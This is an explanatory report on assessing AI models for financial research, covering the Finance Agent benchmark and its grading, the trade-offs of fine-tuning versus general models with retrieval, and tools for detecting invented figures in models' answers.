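FinanceBench, a 2023 set of questions on public companies' filings, was an early standard test. Sarmah's *FinMASEval* reports that GPT-4 with retrieval answered incorrectly or refused to answer 81% of the time. FinanceBench is now mainly of historical interest, and newer tests make the agent search for the documents itself.

Bigeard and colleagues published the first version of Finance Agent, a benchmark of 537 questions written by finance professionals, in 2025. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 46.8% when each category of question counted equally. It took about three minutes and cost $3.79 per question, while a human expert took 16.8 minutes and cost $25.66. They did not measure how often the experts were right, so the comparison covers only speed and price. Since o3 answered 51.4% of all questions correctly, it cost about $7.40 per correct answer,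 not counting the cost of checking which answers were correct.

At the start of 2026, Vals AI replaced vague dates in the questions, such as "current year", with exact ones and told the models not to round intermediate results. By June, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 64.37% on the revised version (1.1).

Version 2 was harder. It has 927 expert-reviewed questions, of which 27 are public and 450 are available under licence. Reported scores come only from the remaining 450, which Vals AI keeps private so that developers cannot train their models on them. The questions are at the level of an investment bank's second- or third-year analyst, and many depend on details in footnotes. An agent has two hours for each and can use six tools:

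- a search of the US regulator's filings
- a web search
- a tool that downloads web pages
- a tool that answers queries about the downloaded text
- a calculator
- a history of share prices

Each model takes the test three times, and Vals AI averages the results. The graders are a jury of three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They mark every answer against a list of weighted checks, some of which are "dealbreakers", meaning facts or figures without which the answer is useless. The main score gives partial credit:

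Partial credit = 0 if any dealbreaker fails; otherwise Σ(wᵢ × sᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score on check i and wᵢ is its weight. The all-pass score is 100% if every check passes and 0% otherwise. Suppose the client asks about the company's debt, and the checks are the total owed (a dealbreaker with weight 5), the year the largest loan is due (weight 3) and the interest rate (weight 2). An answer that omits only the interest rate gets 80% partial credit but 0% on the all-pass score. An answer with the wrong total gets 0% on both.

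The best scores on version 2 rose quickly during 2026.

| Month | Best partial credit | Best all-pass | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 57.86% | about 46% | about 12 |
| August | 60.60% | 50.88% | 9.7 |
| October | 65.40% | 55.79% | 9.6 |

In October, Vals AI's page for version 2 gave both 50.88% and 55.79% as the best all-pass result. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a buyer's guide from a vendor, lists 50.88% for the model that led in August, so that figure was out of date and 55.79% is correct for October. Vals AI had left old numbers in place before. In June, the same page gave the best partial-credit score as 57.86% in one paragraph and 52% in another.

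The average combines very different scores for different tasks. In October, the best score was 84.8% for earnings analysis, which compares a company's results with earlier forecasts, and 34.5% for financial modelling, where no model had exceeded 23% in June. The client's questions about profits and debt are closer to the easier tasks, while a question about what the shares are worth would be among the harder ones.

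Vals AI has since replaced version 2 with version 2.1. Its *Vals Index* (2026), which combines several benchmarks, gives a breakdown for 15 models. In the November 25 results, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of these models on version 2.1, with 69.5%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.6%. Both the test and the models changed, so the rise from 65.40% is not a clean measure of progress. If the gap between partial credit and all-pass is still about ten points, the best model answers roughly 60% of the questions without error.

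The index also shows that skill with spreadsheets is a poor guide to how well a model answers questions from filings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 76.0% on version 1.1 of the Excel benchmark, close to Fable 5.2's 77.4%. On Finance Agent, which tests answers from filings, it scored 60.7%, almost nine points below Fable 5.2.

### Objections to the grading

Language models make mistakes when they grade, so some answers marked wrong may be correct. The best evidence comes from Kim and Huang, who reviewed by hand all 524 answers that their model grader had marked wrong for agents with database access. They found that 13 had been misgraded, mostly because of minus signs, rounding or answers that gave a number in several formats. Correcting these mistakes would raise the agents' average accuracy across 4,000 answers by only about 0.3 percentage points. However, Kim and Huang did not check the answers marked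 correct, so the grader may have accepted some wrong answers. Their questions also had a single number as the answer, which is much easier to grade than an explanation of a company's accounts.

A jury of three models should grade more consistently than one, and specific checks leave less room for subjective judgement than an overall mark. But the models in the version 2 jury came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models also compete for the top places. If graders favour answers written in their own style, the jury would tend to help those three companies over others.

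A change of grader in the Excel benchmark gives some idea of how much this could matter. When Vals AI switched the judge to GPT-6 Luna for version 1.1, five of the seven models with scores in both versions moved by about one point or less. Wonder rose from 67.1% to 72.5%, and Wonder Full rose from 71.9% to 75.0%. Ordinary variation between runs may explain part of these changes. The judge affects only the half of the score that comes from workbooks built from scratch, so if it caused all of Wonder's gain, it raised that half by about 11 points. Small differences between leading models are therefore a weak reason to choose one over another.

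I worry more that errors in the questions and answer keys limit how high any model can score than that they favor some models over others.

The samples for version 1.1 still included the Salesforce question about a nonexistent quarter, even though finance experts had reviewed the data. The Centene answer key penalises responses that mention rebates, although the company's balance sheet records them. A model can lose marks on such questions for being right, so 100% may not be attainable. Vals AI stopped running its *CorpFin* (2026) test on long credit agreements because scores had levelled off, although the best was only 73.19%. Scores may have levelled off so low because all the models share a weakness, or because many of the remaining questions are ambiguous or have faulty answer keys.

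Another complaint is that strict numerical tolerances fail answers that are good enough in practice. Version 2 tightened the limits, and Vals AI describes a small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, that built a cash flow valuation in 34 turns but lost most of the marks because its figures were close to the targets but outside the tolerance. The Centene example, however, is a good argument for strictness. The two ratios, 86.22% and 83.11%, differ by less than 4%, so the 10% tolerance that Shah and colleagues used for revenue recalled from memory would accept either, even though only one is above the floor.

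Valuations are harder to grade because they depend on assumptions about which competent analysts disagree. One common formula divides next year's cash flow by the difference between the required return and the long-term growth rate. With a cash flow of $100 million, a required return of 9% and growth of 3%, the company is worth about $1,667 million, but with growth of 2.5% it is worth about $1,538 million, or 8% less. A tight tolerance tests the calculation when the question specifies the growth rate, but otherwise it tests whether the model happened to choose the examiner's rate. Vals AI requires every question to have a single unambiguous answer, which should prevent this problem, but the Centene question shows that the requirement is hard to meet.

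Partial credit is the better guide to how much time a model saves an analyst who will rework the draft, since an answer that is 80% complete still helps. A firm that plans to send answers straight to clients should use the all-pass score. On version 2, the best model failed at least one check on 44% of the questions, though some of those failures were minor omissions that a client would never notice. Partial credit can reward sound working that leads to a wrong result. AllMind reports that the leader on another test, BigFinanceBench, earned 67.1% of the marks for its working but got 53.4% of the final answers right.

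## Choosing between a general model and a financially trained one

The leading models on Finance Agent are general models trained on text of all kinds. A firm can connect such a model to its documents through retrieval, fine-tune a model on financial examples, or train a new one largely on financial text.

### What each option changes

Training from scratch starts with random parameters and lets the developer choose all the training text, but a large model needs an enormous amount of text and often millions of dollars of computing. Financial text alone is not enough, because the model also has to learn ordinary language and reasoning from what the developer chooses.

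Fine-tuning starts from a finished model. A popular low-cost method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. The parameters sit in large tables of numbers, and for a table W the corrected version is:

W′ = W + B × A

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so training sets only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. One graphics card is enough to train a small model this way. But the correction affects everything the model writes, including answers to requests unlike any of the training examples.

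Some developers take a middle course called continued training, in which a finished general model reads a large amount of additional financial text.

| Option | What changes in the model | Main costs | When a fact changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Every parameter | Computing and a vast text collection | Train further on new text |
| Fine-tuning | Some parameters, or a small added set | Expert examples and testing, both repeated for each new base model | Write new examples and train again |
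| General model with retrieval | Nothing | A document search, and more text to process for each question | Replace the document |

Many firms use fine-tuning for the form of the answer and retrieval for the facts.

### From BloombergGPT to general models

Bloomberg, the financial data company, took the most expensive option in 2023, when Wu, Irsoy and colleagues trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, on a collection that was about half financial text. FinGPT, an open-source project from the same year, fine-tuned existing open models with LoRA. Its developers put the cost at under $300 per round of training and estimated that BloombergGPT had cost about $3 million.

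BloombergGPT's advantage was short-lived. It scored 43% on ConvFinQA, a test of linked questions about company reports. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) reported 76% for GPT-4, which had no special financial training. Later finance models tend to be built on general models. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) describes two such models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.

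Researchers also used professional exams to compare models, especially the three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification for investment analysts. The original ChatGPT struggled with mock exams in 2023. By the end of 2025, *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* reported that most of the leading general models it tested passed all three levels. These exams no longer distinguish between good models. They were always a limited guide to analysts' work, because each question supplies the facts needed to answer it and always has an answer. They do not test whether a model can find the right filing or recognise that a figure is missing.

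General models are still ahead on harder tests. In the final results for version 2 of Finance Agent, the only model with finance in its name was Ling 3.0 Flash Fin, which came 26th of 81. The best general model scored about ten points higher.

Product names can mislead buyers about whether a model was trained for finance. *大厂Agent集体杀入金融腹地*, Zheng's September 2026 article on technology companies' push into finance, describes Google's Gemini Enterprise for Financial Services, which has more than 50 finance "skills", or packaged abilities for particular tasks, and connections to data providers such as FactSet and Moody's. OpenAI and Anthropic make comparable additions to their general products. Nothing in these descriptions implies a separately trained financial model, so a buyer should ask what a finance edition changes.

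### A fine-tuning experiment that backfired

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at a task the firm cares about. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) compared Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with two fine-tuned versions of it. They trained the "finance" version on about 1,000 synthetic examples of summarising financial text and extracting key points and risks. For the "numeracy" version, they added 500 questions and answers on financial concepts and 2,000 calculations. The training took a few hours in total on one graphics card.

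Each version then summarised 240 short passages, 80 from real 10-Ks and the rest synthetic. Half contained absolute quantities, such as sums of money, and the other half contained none, though they could include percentages. Software flagged a summary as an overt hallucination if it stated an amount of money that was not in the passage.

| Summaries flagged for an invented amount | Original | Finance | Numeracy |
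|---|---|---|---|
| All 240 passages | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| 120 passages without amounts | 0.8% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| 120 passages with amounts | 11.7% | 69.2% | 91.7% |

The abstract gives 98% for the numeracy version, but the tables in the body show 218 of 240 summaries, or 90.8%. The figure for the original model also varies: it appears as 5.4% and 5.8%, while the detailed count is 15 of 240, or 6.25%. This discrepancy hardly matters because the original model invented almost nothing. Of those 15 summaries, 14 came from real filings that contained amounts, and when Li and Liu inspected such cases, they found that the model had copied the amounts correctly and the software had misread them.

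The passages without amounts give the clearest comparison, since any sum of money in their summaries must be invented. The original model invented one in 1 of 120 passages, the finance version in 116 and the numeracy version in 108. The numeracy version's slight advantage over the finance version could be chance, but it doesn't fit Li and Liu's conclusion that numeracy training makes hallucination worse in all cases. The numeracy version's overall hallucination rate was higher than the finance version's (90.8% against 82.5%) only because it wrote false figures more often on passages that did contain amounts, where it could have copied true ones.

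This also casts some doubt on one remedy Li and Liu suggest, supplying the missing figures through retrieval. On the synthetic passages with amounts, the software flagged 95% of the numeracy version's summaries and none of the original model's, so giving the numeracy version the right passage would not have been enough.

### Where the invented figures came from

Many of the false amounts recurred across summaries. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the finance version's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" in half of the numeracy version's, whatever the passage was about. Li and Liu call this template injection, in which the model inserts a stock phrase with a memorized number because it has learned that financial summaries contain a revenue figure, a growth rate and a cash flow.

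One passage, from Nvidia's annual report, gave a 142% rise in data center revenue over a year but no dollar amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The finance version produced a summary with the tone and layout of a professional one, but it reported revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of $1,038 million and a decline in operating income. Nvidia's revenue that year was about $130 billion.

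Some of the inventions contain no number, so a filter that looks for false amounts would miss them. About 7% of the numeracy version's summaries contained the phrase "maintained stable net debt", including its summary of the Nvidia passage, which does not mention debt. Our client wants to know whether the company could struggle to repay what it owes, and would find that phrase reassuring.

On a five-point automatic score, the finance version improved from 3.8 to 4.9 at extracting key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 at extracting risks, but its summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6. A firm that tested only extraction could easily miss this drop. Each task had only ten examples, but the drop is large.

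### Whether more training or different training was to blame

The numeracy version was trained on 3,500 examples and the finance version on 1,000, so the extra hallucinations might have come from more training. To check, Li and Liu trained a fourth version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. Its overt hallucination rate was 64.6%, compared with 82.5% for the finance version and 90.8% for the numeracy version, whose 3,500 examples included calculations. Li and Liu conclude that the content of the training, rather than the amount, caused the increase.

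The fourth version is a weaker control than it looks, because it had largely broken down on synthetic passages. In all 27 of its synthetic outputs that Li and Liu inspected, it repeated one sentence pattern until it ran out of space, which left few chances to invent anything. Li and Liu accept that this makes the 64.6% too low, but say that the 26.2-point gap between it and the numeracy version is unaffected. The gap is measured from the 64.6%, so it must be affected too. The experiment does show that more examples of the same kind did not fix the problem, but it doesn't show how much of the further rise was due to the calculations.

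### Calculating well and knowing when to give no number

Li and Liu's most useful idea is to distinguish numerical competence, getting a calculation right when asked for one, from numerical discipline, giving no amount when the source has none. They tested competence with 50 financial calculations. The original model got none within 1% of the right answer, while a version trained only on calculations got 32% of them within 1% and 6% exactly right. Such training can therefore improve a small model's arithmetic, but 32% is still far too low to use the model without a calculator.

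Practice at calculating does not teach a model that it should sometimes leave a number out, because every training example ends in one. The experiment doesn't quite prove that getting better at calculation made models worse at leaving numbers out, since the model that took the calculation test did not write any of the summaries. But it gives firms a plausible reason not to treat good arithmetic as evidence of reliable summaries.

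The result may not extend to other models. Mistral-7B is small and dates from 2023, and a few thousand examples are very little training. Many of them were synthetic and built on similar sentences, which may have made the stock phrases easy to memorize. Li and Liu did not fine-tune a comparison model on equally repetitive text from another field, so the cause could be narrow training in general rather than financial text. The main measurement is sound. In a sample that two people checked by hand, the software missed 1 of 88 overt hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7 of 54 clean summaries, most of them from the original model.

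### What the Ling models add

A much larger model gained a great deal from financial training. In Vals AI's October 2026 results for Finance Agent version 2, the financially trained Ling 3.0 Flash Fin scored 54.93%, while the general Ling 3.0 Flash scored 30.31%. Both come from Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay. Each has 124 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, which keeps it cheap to run.

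The model card, Ant Group's *Ling-3.0-flash-Fin*, describes the finance version as the general model after continued training on financial data, with the same architecture. This makes the pair a better comparison than two unrelated models. The finance version used about 31% fewer tokens per question, so its higher score did not come from processing more text. The two models may have been tested at different temperatures (a lower temperature makes the choice of words more predictable). Vals AI's *Ling 3.0 Flash* lists 0.6 for the general model, while Ant Group recommends 1.0 for the finance version. That difference seems unlikely to explain a 25-point gap.

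It is harder to say what the model learned from the extra training. Finance Agent requires a model to search for filings, choose among them and use a calculator over many steps, and a model could improve at all of this without learning more about finance. In the model card, Ant Group (2026) claims particular strength in choosing sources and in tasks that rely on tools. It also reports that financial institutions and experts helped to define the tasks, and lists Finance Agent among the tests it used. The scored questions are private, so the model is unlikely to have memorized them, but training on similar tasks could help it more on this test than in ordinary use. To separate these effects, researchers could give both Ling models the relevant passages and a calculator, so that neither has to search. If most of the gap between them remained, financial knowledge would be the more likely cause.

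The scores of other cheap models suggest that the general Ling model had an unusually low starting point.

| Model | Finance Agent v2 | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ling 3.0 Flash | 30.31% | $0.05 |
| Ling 3.0 Flash Fin | 54.93% | $0.04 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 56.28% | $0.07 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57.85% | $0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.40% | $4.38 |

The general models MiMo and GLM both scored slightly higher than the finance version of Ling and cost a few cents more. Financial training raised Ling to about their level, but a buyer could have got a similar result by choosing a different general model.

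The Ling scores do not contradict Li and Liu, because the two tests measure different things. Finance Agent scores models on finding and calculating figures that exist, but it does not separately score how often they invent an amount when summarising a passage that contains none. Ling Fin might do very well on Li and Liu's passages, or it might have picked up stock phrases of its own, so a firm that plans to use it for summaries would have to check.

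### Small models for narrow jobs

Theerthala (2025), in *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, for personal finance. The training set had about 19,000 examples that combined questions on topics such as budgeting, debt and retirement with findings from behavioural finance, the study of how people actually make financial decisions. A jury of language models, which did not know which model had written each answer, rated the fine-tuned model about level with models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on accuracy, fluency and personalization, and it cost about 80% less to run.

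That is a good result for a small model, but it offers a saving rather than better quality, and the larger models performed well below the leading ones of the time. A jury of models may also rate an answer highly because it sounds considerate. For our client, it matters more whether the answer takes the card debt into account, which a personalization rating does not necessarily capture.

The case for fine-tuning is stronger when the output is a judgement that experts make repeatedly and find hard to put into words. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied one such task at the investment firm Bridgewater, which was to sort through news, research and company documents for information relevant to an investment decision. A model that they fine-tuned on experts' labels did better than leading general models and cost much less. They worked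 with Thinking Machines, which published the result and sells the fine-tuning service they used, so buyers have reason to want to see it repeated elsewhere. The result is still plausible, because the experts' labels contain information that general models were not trained on, and a model that only sorts documents does not have to produce revenue figures, which it might make up.

### A rule for choosing

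A firm should begin with a general model, retrieval and clear instructions, and then look at the errors that remain. If the model lacks facts or uses outdated ones, the firm should improve its documents and search. If the model has the right facts but keeps getting the house format wrong, misusing a tool or classifying documents differently from the firm's experts, fine-tuning may help. The experts must be able to supply enough good examples, and the task must come up often enough to justify the work. Training from scratch makes sense for very few firms. A need to keep client data in-house is a reason to choose a model with open weights, which a firm can download and run privately, but that need alone is not a reason to choose a model with financial training.

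Price comparisons should include the cost of errors. GLM 5.3 Flash costs six cents more per question than Ling Fin and scores 2.9 points higher, so the equivalent of one more correct answer costs about $2. Most firms would pay that to save a reviewer from correcting an answer. Moving from Ling Fin to Gemini 4 Argon costs about $41 for the same gain, which is reasonable before a large investment but not for routine questions.

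Anyone who fine-tunes a model should test it before and after on the same passages. A suitable set would have 100 passages from real filings that contain the amounts a summary needs and 100 that contain none, all excluded from the training examples. Both versions summarise every passage with the same instructions. A reviewer then counts invented amounts, wrongly copied amounts, unsupported claims in words (such as "stable debt") and important figures left out. Counting omissions matters because a model that repeats one sentence, like Li and Liu's fourth version, would otherwise look safe.

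Even if a model invents nothing in n test passages, the true rate at which it invents information could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is 3% for 100 passages and 7.5% for 40, so a larger test set gives stronger evidence.

Li and Liu propose that a model should not be used on text without amounts if it invents amounts in more than 20% of such passages. They also propose keeping overt hallucinations below 5% overall. Even the original Mistral would fail the 5% limit because of the software's false alarms, so a person should read whatever the software flags. They also suggest listing every figure that appears in more than 10% of the summaries, a quick check that would have exposed "USD 1011 million". The firm should keep the fine-tuned version only if it improves performance on its intended task and invents no more than the original did.

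## Checking an answer before anyone relies on it

Even a well-chosen model gives some wrong answers, so a firm needs to check its answers before anyone acts on them. Software can compare each claim with its source, recalculate the figures, have a second model judge the answer, or read signals inside the model that produced it.

| Check | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare claims with the source | Misquoted figures and unsupported statements | A source that is itself wrong or out of date |
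| Recalculate | Wrong arithmetic, and a wrong formula if the software knows the right one | Correct arithmetic on figures from the wrong table |
| Ask a second model | Potentially any error, including a poor explanation | Errors that sound plausible |
| Read internal signals | Some errors that the model states with confidence | The cause of the error, which it cannot identify |

In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced 190 wrong answers from financial agents to their earliest cause. In 76% of them the evidence was missing, wrong or unsupported, and in 17% the agent had used a wrong definition, formula or interpretation. Arithmetic and sign errors explained only two answers, about 1%. A language model classified the causes and nobody checked its work, but the differences are too large for a few misclassified answers to change the overall pattern.

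One agent had to describe how Walmart's business outside the United States had performed. It opened the wrong income table and reported that foreign income had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. Repeating the agent's calculation would have given the same wrong answer, because the figures came from the wrong table.

### Checking claim by claim

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, describe a system that checks an answer in small pieces. Suppose a model tells our client, "Revenue was $4.2 billion in 2025, and the gross margin was 62.4%." The system works through these steps:

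1. It searches the filings for passages and tables that bear on the question.
2. It splits the answer into claims that can be true or false separately, here the revenue and the margin.
3. It assigns each claim to one of six types: a number, a time, a fact about a person or company, a comparison, a rule, or a calculated figure.
4. It matches each claim to evidence. For the revenue, it compares the value, unit, period and company with a table cell.
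5. For a calculated figure, it picks a formula from a library of 47, takes the inputs from the tables and recalculates, allowing a difference of 0.5%.
6. It labels each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
7. It rewrites any claim that is contradicted or unverifiable and cites the table cell or paragraph it used.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods sold. If the filing gives revenue of $4,200 million and costs of $1,760 million, the margin is (4,200 − 1,760) / 4,200, or 58.1%, so the system would contradict the second claim.

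On a test of 1,200 answers, the system's small detector caught 90.2% of the false claims, and 92.7% of the claims it flagged were false. It did worse when a false number was close to the true one. On 50 claims with values within 5% of the truth, it caught 71.4%. The wrong ratio in the Centene example is in that range. The test answers came from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are now old. Newer models may make fewer crude errors, with a larger share of their wrong numbers close to the true ones.

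The rewriting step can introduce new errors, as it did in 4.1% of a sample of 300 rewritten claims. In one claim, the system changed a false improvement in operating margin of 3.2 percentage points to 1.2, when the true figure was 1.1. For advice to clients, it seems safer to flag a false claim and leave the correction to a person, because a rewritten answer no longer shows that anything was wrong.

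Twenty-four analysts at one firm tried the system for four weeks on 1,847 questions. They reported 27 errors that it had missed, and 56% of these involved calculated figures. Guo and colleagues put the miss rate at 3.8%. The true rate was probably higher, because this counts only the misses that analysts noticed, and the researchers describe wrong calculated figures as the hardest errors for people to catch.

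A "supported" label measures only faithfulness to the retrieved source, which may itself be out of date.

### Recalculating from the filed accounts

Recalculation is more useful when the software finds the inputs and the formula for itself. US companies file their accounts in XBRL, a machine-readable format that tags each figure with its item, period and unit. The system that Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, built uses these tags. It takes the formula from the question, from relationships between items that the company has filed, or from a list of standard definitions. Then it accepts an answer if

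|v̂ − v| ≤ τ

where v̂ is the recalculated value, v is the model's answer and τ is half a unit in the last digit reported. For Apple's operating expenses in 2025, the system adds research and development to selling and administrative costs: $34,550 million + $27,601 million = $62,151 million. An answer of $62,152 million would fail. If the system cannot establish the inputs or the formula, it abstains.

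Across six models and three sets of questions, the system accepted no answer known to be wrong, but it rejected many correct ones. On 600 questions about company accounts, it rejected 40 of GPT-5.5's answers, 37 of which were correct. In one false rejection, the system checked a correct 2025 figure against 2026 data.

Those 600 questions also suit the method unusually well, because Hall and colleagues built them from the same kind of filed relationships that the system uses for checking. On 67 questions from FinanceBench, the system abstained on 20 of GPT-5.5's answers. A firm could add simpler tests of whether the accounts are consistent. The rule-based checker in *FinVerBench* (2026) applies 11 tests of sums within a statement and four tests of links between statements, and compares one year with the next.

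Guan and colleagues combined recalculation with rules about publication dates, sources, comparability and definitions. They tested this combined check on 357 answers from agents, 190 of which were wrong.

| Check | Right answers accepted, of 167 | Wrong answers accepted, of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 167 | 190 |
| Second model | 155 | 120 |
| *FinVerify* | 69 | 21 |

The rules held back most of the wrong answers but also more than half of the right ones, and 23% of the answers they accepted were still wrong. The comparison with the second model is probably biased toward the rules, because Guan and colleagues designed the rules after studying the same 190 errors, and the second model could not read all the filing tables that the rules used.

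### Asking a second model

A second model is the most flexible check because it can judge explanations as well as numbers, but it is hard to predict how strict it will be. In the table above, it accepted 63% of the wrong answers. On the 600 questions about company accounts, Guan and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 both to write the answers and to judge them, but it rejected about half of its own right answers.

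Hall and colleagues used a judge to check GPT-5.5's answers to 403 questions, and it approved almost all of them. It accepted 31 wrong answers, and its published scores imply that it rejected at most two others that were wrong. The judge's accuracy was still 92.1% because GPT-5.5 was usually right. A firm should therefore measure separately how often a judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones, using answers from the model the firm plans to deploy. Published scores are a poor substitute because benchmarks define and count hallucinations in different ways, as *Mycelium* (2026) points out.

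### PHANTOM and nine kinds of hallucination

*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that tests whether a detector can recognise unfaithful answers about long financial documents. Ji and colleagues took short passages from four types of US filing, including 10-Ks and the proxy statements sent to shareholders before a vote. A Llama model wrote a faithful and a hallucinated answer to questions about each passage, and people checked a subset. Ji and colleagues then surrounded the passages with more text from real filings, up to 30,000 tokens, and placed the evidence at the beginning, middle or end.

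About 81% of PHANTOM's hallucinations misrepresent the source, so an overall score gives little information about other errors. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) had a model attempt nine kinds of hallucination for each of 454 questions, producing 4,086 examples. A separate check confirmed that 3,654 were hallucinations. The baseline detector, a prompted language model, classified 80.2% of the examples correctly, but its miss rate varied widely.

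| Kind of hallucination | Missed by the baseline detector |
|---|---|
| Written in PHANTOM's original style | 46.8% |
| Reasoning error | 38.2% |
| Drift from the instruction | 28.5% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Reasoning hallucination | 23.6% |
| Wrong person, company or other entity | 17.6% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| False statement about regulation | 5.3% |

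The detector caught small edits to a correct answer more reliably than large rewrites. This seems to contradict the *FinGround* result on near misses, but the two studies measure closeness differently. For example, changing "$4.2 billion" to "$42 billion" removes one character but makes the figure ten times larger. An answer can also reason badly from correct numbers, which is a greater danger when our client asks whether the company could struggle to repay its debts.

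Chen and colleagues then wrote a two-stage prompt, in which the detector first decides whether the answer is a hallucination and only then chooses a type. Accuracy rose to 95.6%. But according to the description of the method, the first stage compares the answer with the question, the source and the correct answer. A deployed detector would not have the correct answer, so 95.6% is not a fair estimate of performance in use. Chen and colleagues do not make clear whether the baseline also received the correct answer, so the gain may come from the extra information rather than the two stages.

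The mix of examples also inflates the score. Hallucinations made up 89% of them, so a program that flagged every answer would have scored 89%, well above the baseline. The results by type are hard to use because they leave out the PHANTOM-style answers that the baseline missed most often. They also list the baseline's accuracy on wrong dates as 100%, although the analysis of misses lists a miss rate of 11.1%.

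### How answer length gives the label away

A detector can score well on PHANTOM by measuring answer length, without using the evidence. Across 15,443 pairs, Chen and colleagues found that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. Three-quarters of the hallucinated answers had at least 55 words, while three-quarters of the faithful ones had 55 or fewer. A rule that flagged every answer longer than 55 words would be right about 75% of the time.

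A rule that flags answers for being long would be useless to our client. It would pass the sentence "The company has no debt" even if it were false, and flag a careful explanation of when each loan falls due. The problem also exists outside finance. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that length alone often matches or beats more sophisticated hallucination detectors.

Other features of the wording can reveal whether an answer is labelled right or wrong. Researchers often score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *PARALLAX* (2026) tested a method that uses only the surface text. The method scored 0.69 to 0.98 on benchmarks that put a ready-made answer into the prompt, but about 0.50 when models wrote their own answers.

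One remedy is to compare detectors on answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) used this method to compare a detector that reads a model's internal state with an outside judge. The internal detector scored higher in every length band, for example 0.966 compared with 0.894 on the shortest answers, so length does not explain its lead.

### Reading signals inside the model

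Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested whether a model's hidden states can be used to detect errors in answers it appears confident about. Three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters (Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2) answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA and 1,138 from TAT-QA, two sets of numerical questions about filings. For each question in a large sample, Wang then generated eight more answers and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it.

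On FinQA, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong, so asking the same model again would not have exposed them. For each model, Wang trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability that an answer is correct:

m = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the average hidden state over the answer's tokens, taken two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Wang tested the probe on documents not used in training.

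Among confident answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.68 to 0.77 across both sets of questions. The best low-compute alternative, using either token probabilities or the model's own verdict on whether its answer was true, scored 0.55 to 0.63. In a pilot, a probe on a model with random parameters scored about 0.63, apparently from surface features of the text, so these features may also account for part of the trained probe's score. On TAT-QA, two of the three models made too few confident errors to establish that the probe had an advantage.

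The probe is most useful for deciding what to review first. For Qwen3, checking the 20% of answers that the probe ranked as most suspicious would catch 45% of all errors, compared with 37% when ranking by the model's own verdict and 20% when choosing at random. But Qwen3 got 30% of the FinQA questions wrong, so out of 1,000 answers, reviewers would find about 135 of 301 errors, and about 166 (21%) of the 800 unread answers would still be wrong.

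The method needs access to hidden states, so a firm cannot use it on a model it reaches only through another company's service. A probe trained on one set of questions lost 0.07 to 0.16 AUROC when tested on the other set, where it usually did worse than the signals that take little compute. Wang tested only small models and numerical answers, so the results may not extend to larger models or written advice.

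### How many errors get through

How far a client can trust an answer that has passed a detector depends on the detector's miss rate, its false alarm rate and how often the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The detector flags 45 of the 900 correct answers (5%) and misses 10 of the 100 wrong ones (10%). Then 865 answers pass, and about 1.2% of them are wrong.

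| Share of errors missed | Wrong answers passed | All answers passed | Share of passed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | about 5 | 860 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |
| 46.8% | about 47 | 902 | 5.2% |

The first and last rows use the lowest and highest miss rates of Chen and colleagues' baseline. In general, if e is the share of answers that are wrong, m the share of errors missed and f the share of good answers flagged, then

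share of passed answers that are wrong = e × m / [e × m + (1 − e) × (1 − f)]

When a model makes fewer errors, a larger share of the detector's flags are false alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, a detector that caught 90% of errors would flag 9 wrong answers and about 50 good ones. About five in six flags would be false alarms, and reviewers may stop taking them seriously.

Adding a second detector with the same error rates helps only if it misses different errors from the first. If the two detectors' mistakes are independent, only 1 of the original 100 errors gets through, but the number of good answers flagged rises from 45 to about 88.

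### What a human reviewer should examine

Given how agents fail, a reviewer should start with the source, checking that the company, period, table and unit are right and that no later filing has revised the figure. The reviewer should then check how each ratio is defined. Software can do most of the arithmetic, but Guo and colleagues recommend that a person check every number when a small error could change the decision.

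In the *FinGround* pilot, analysts strongly preferred citations to a specific table cell, which let them check a claim in seconds rather than minutes. They most valued a note of the exact conflict, such as $4.2 billion in the source but $4.8 billion in the answer.

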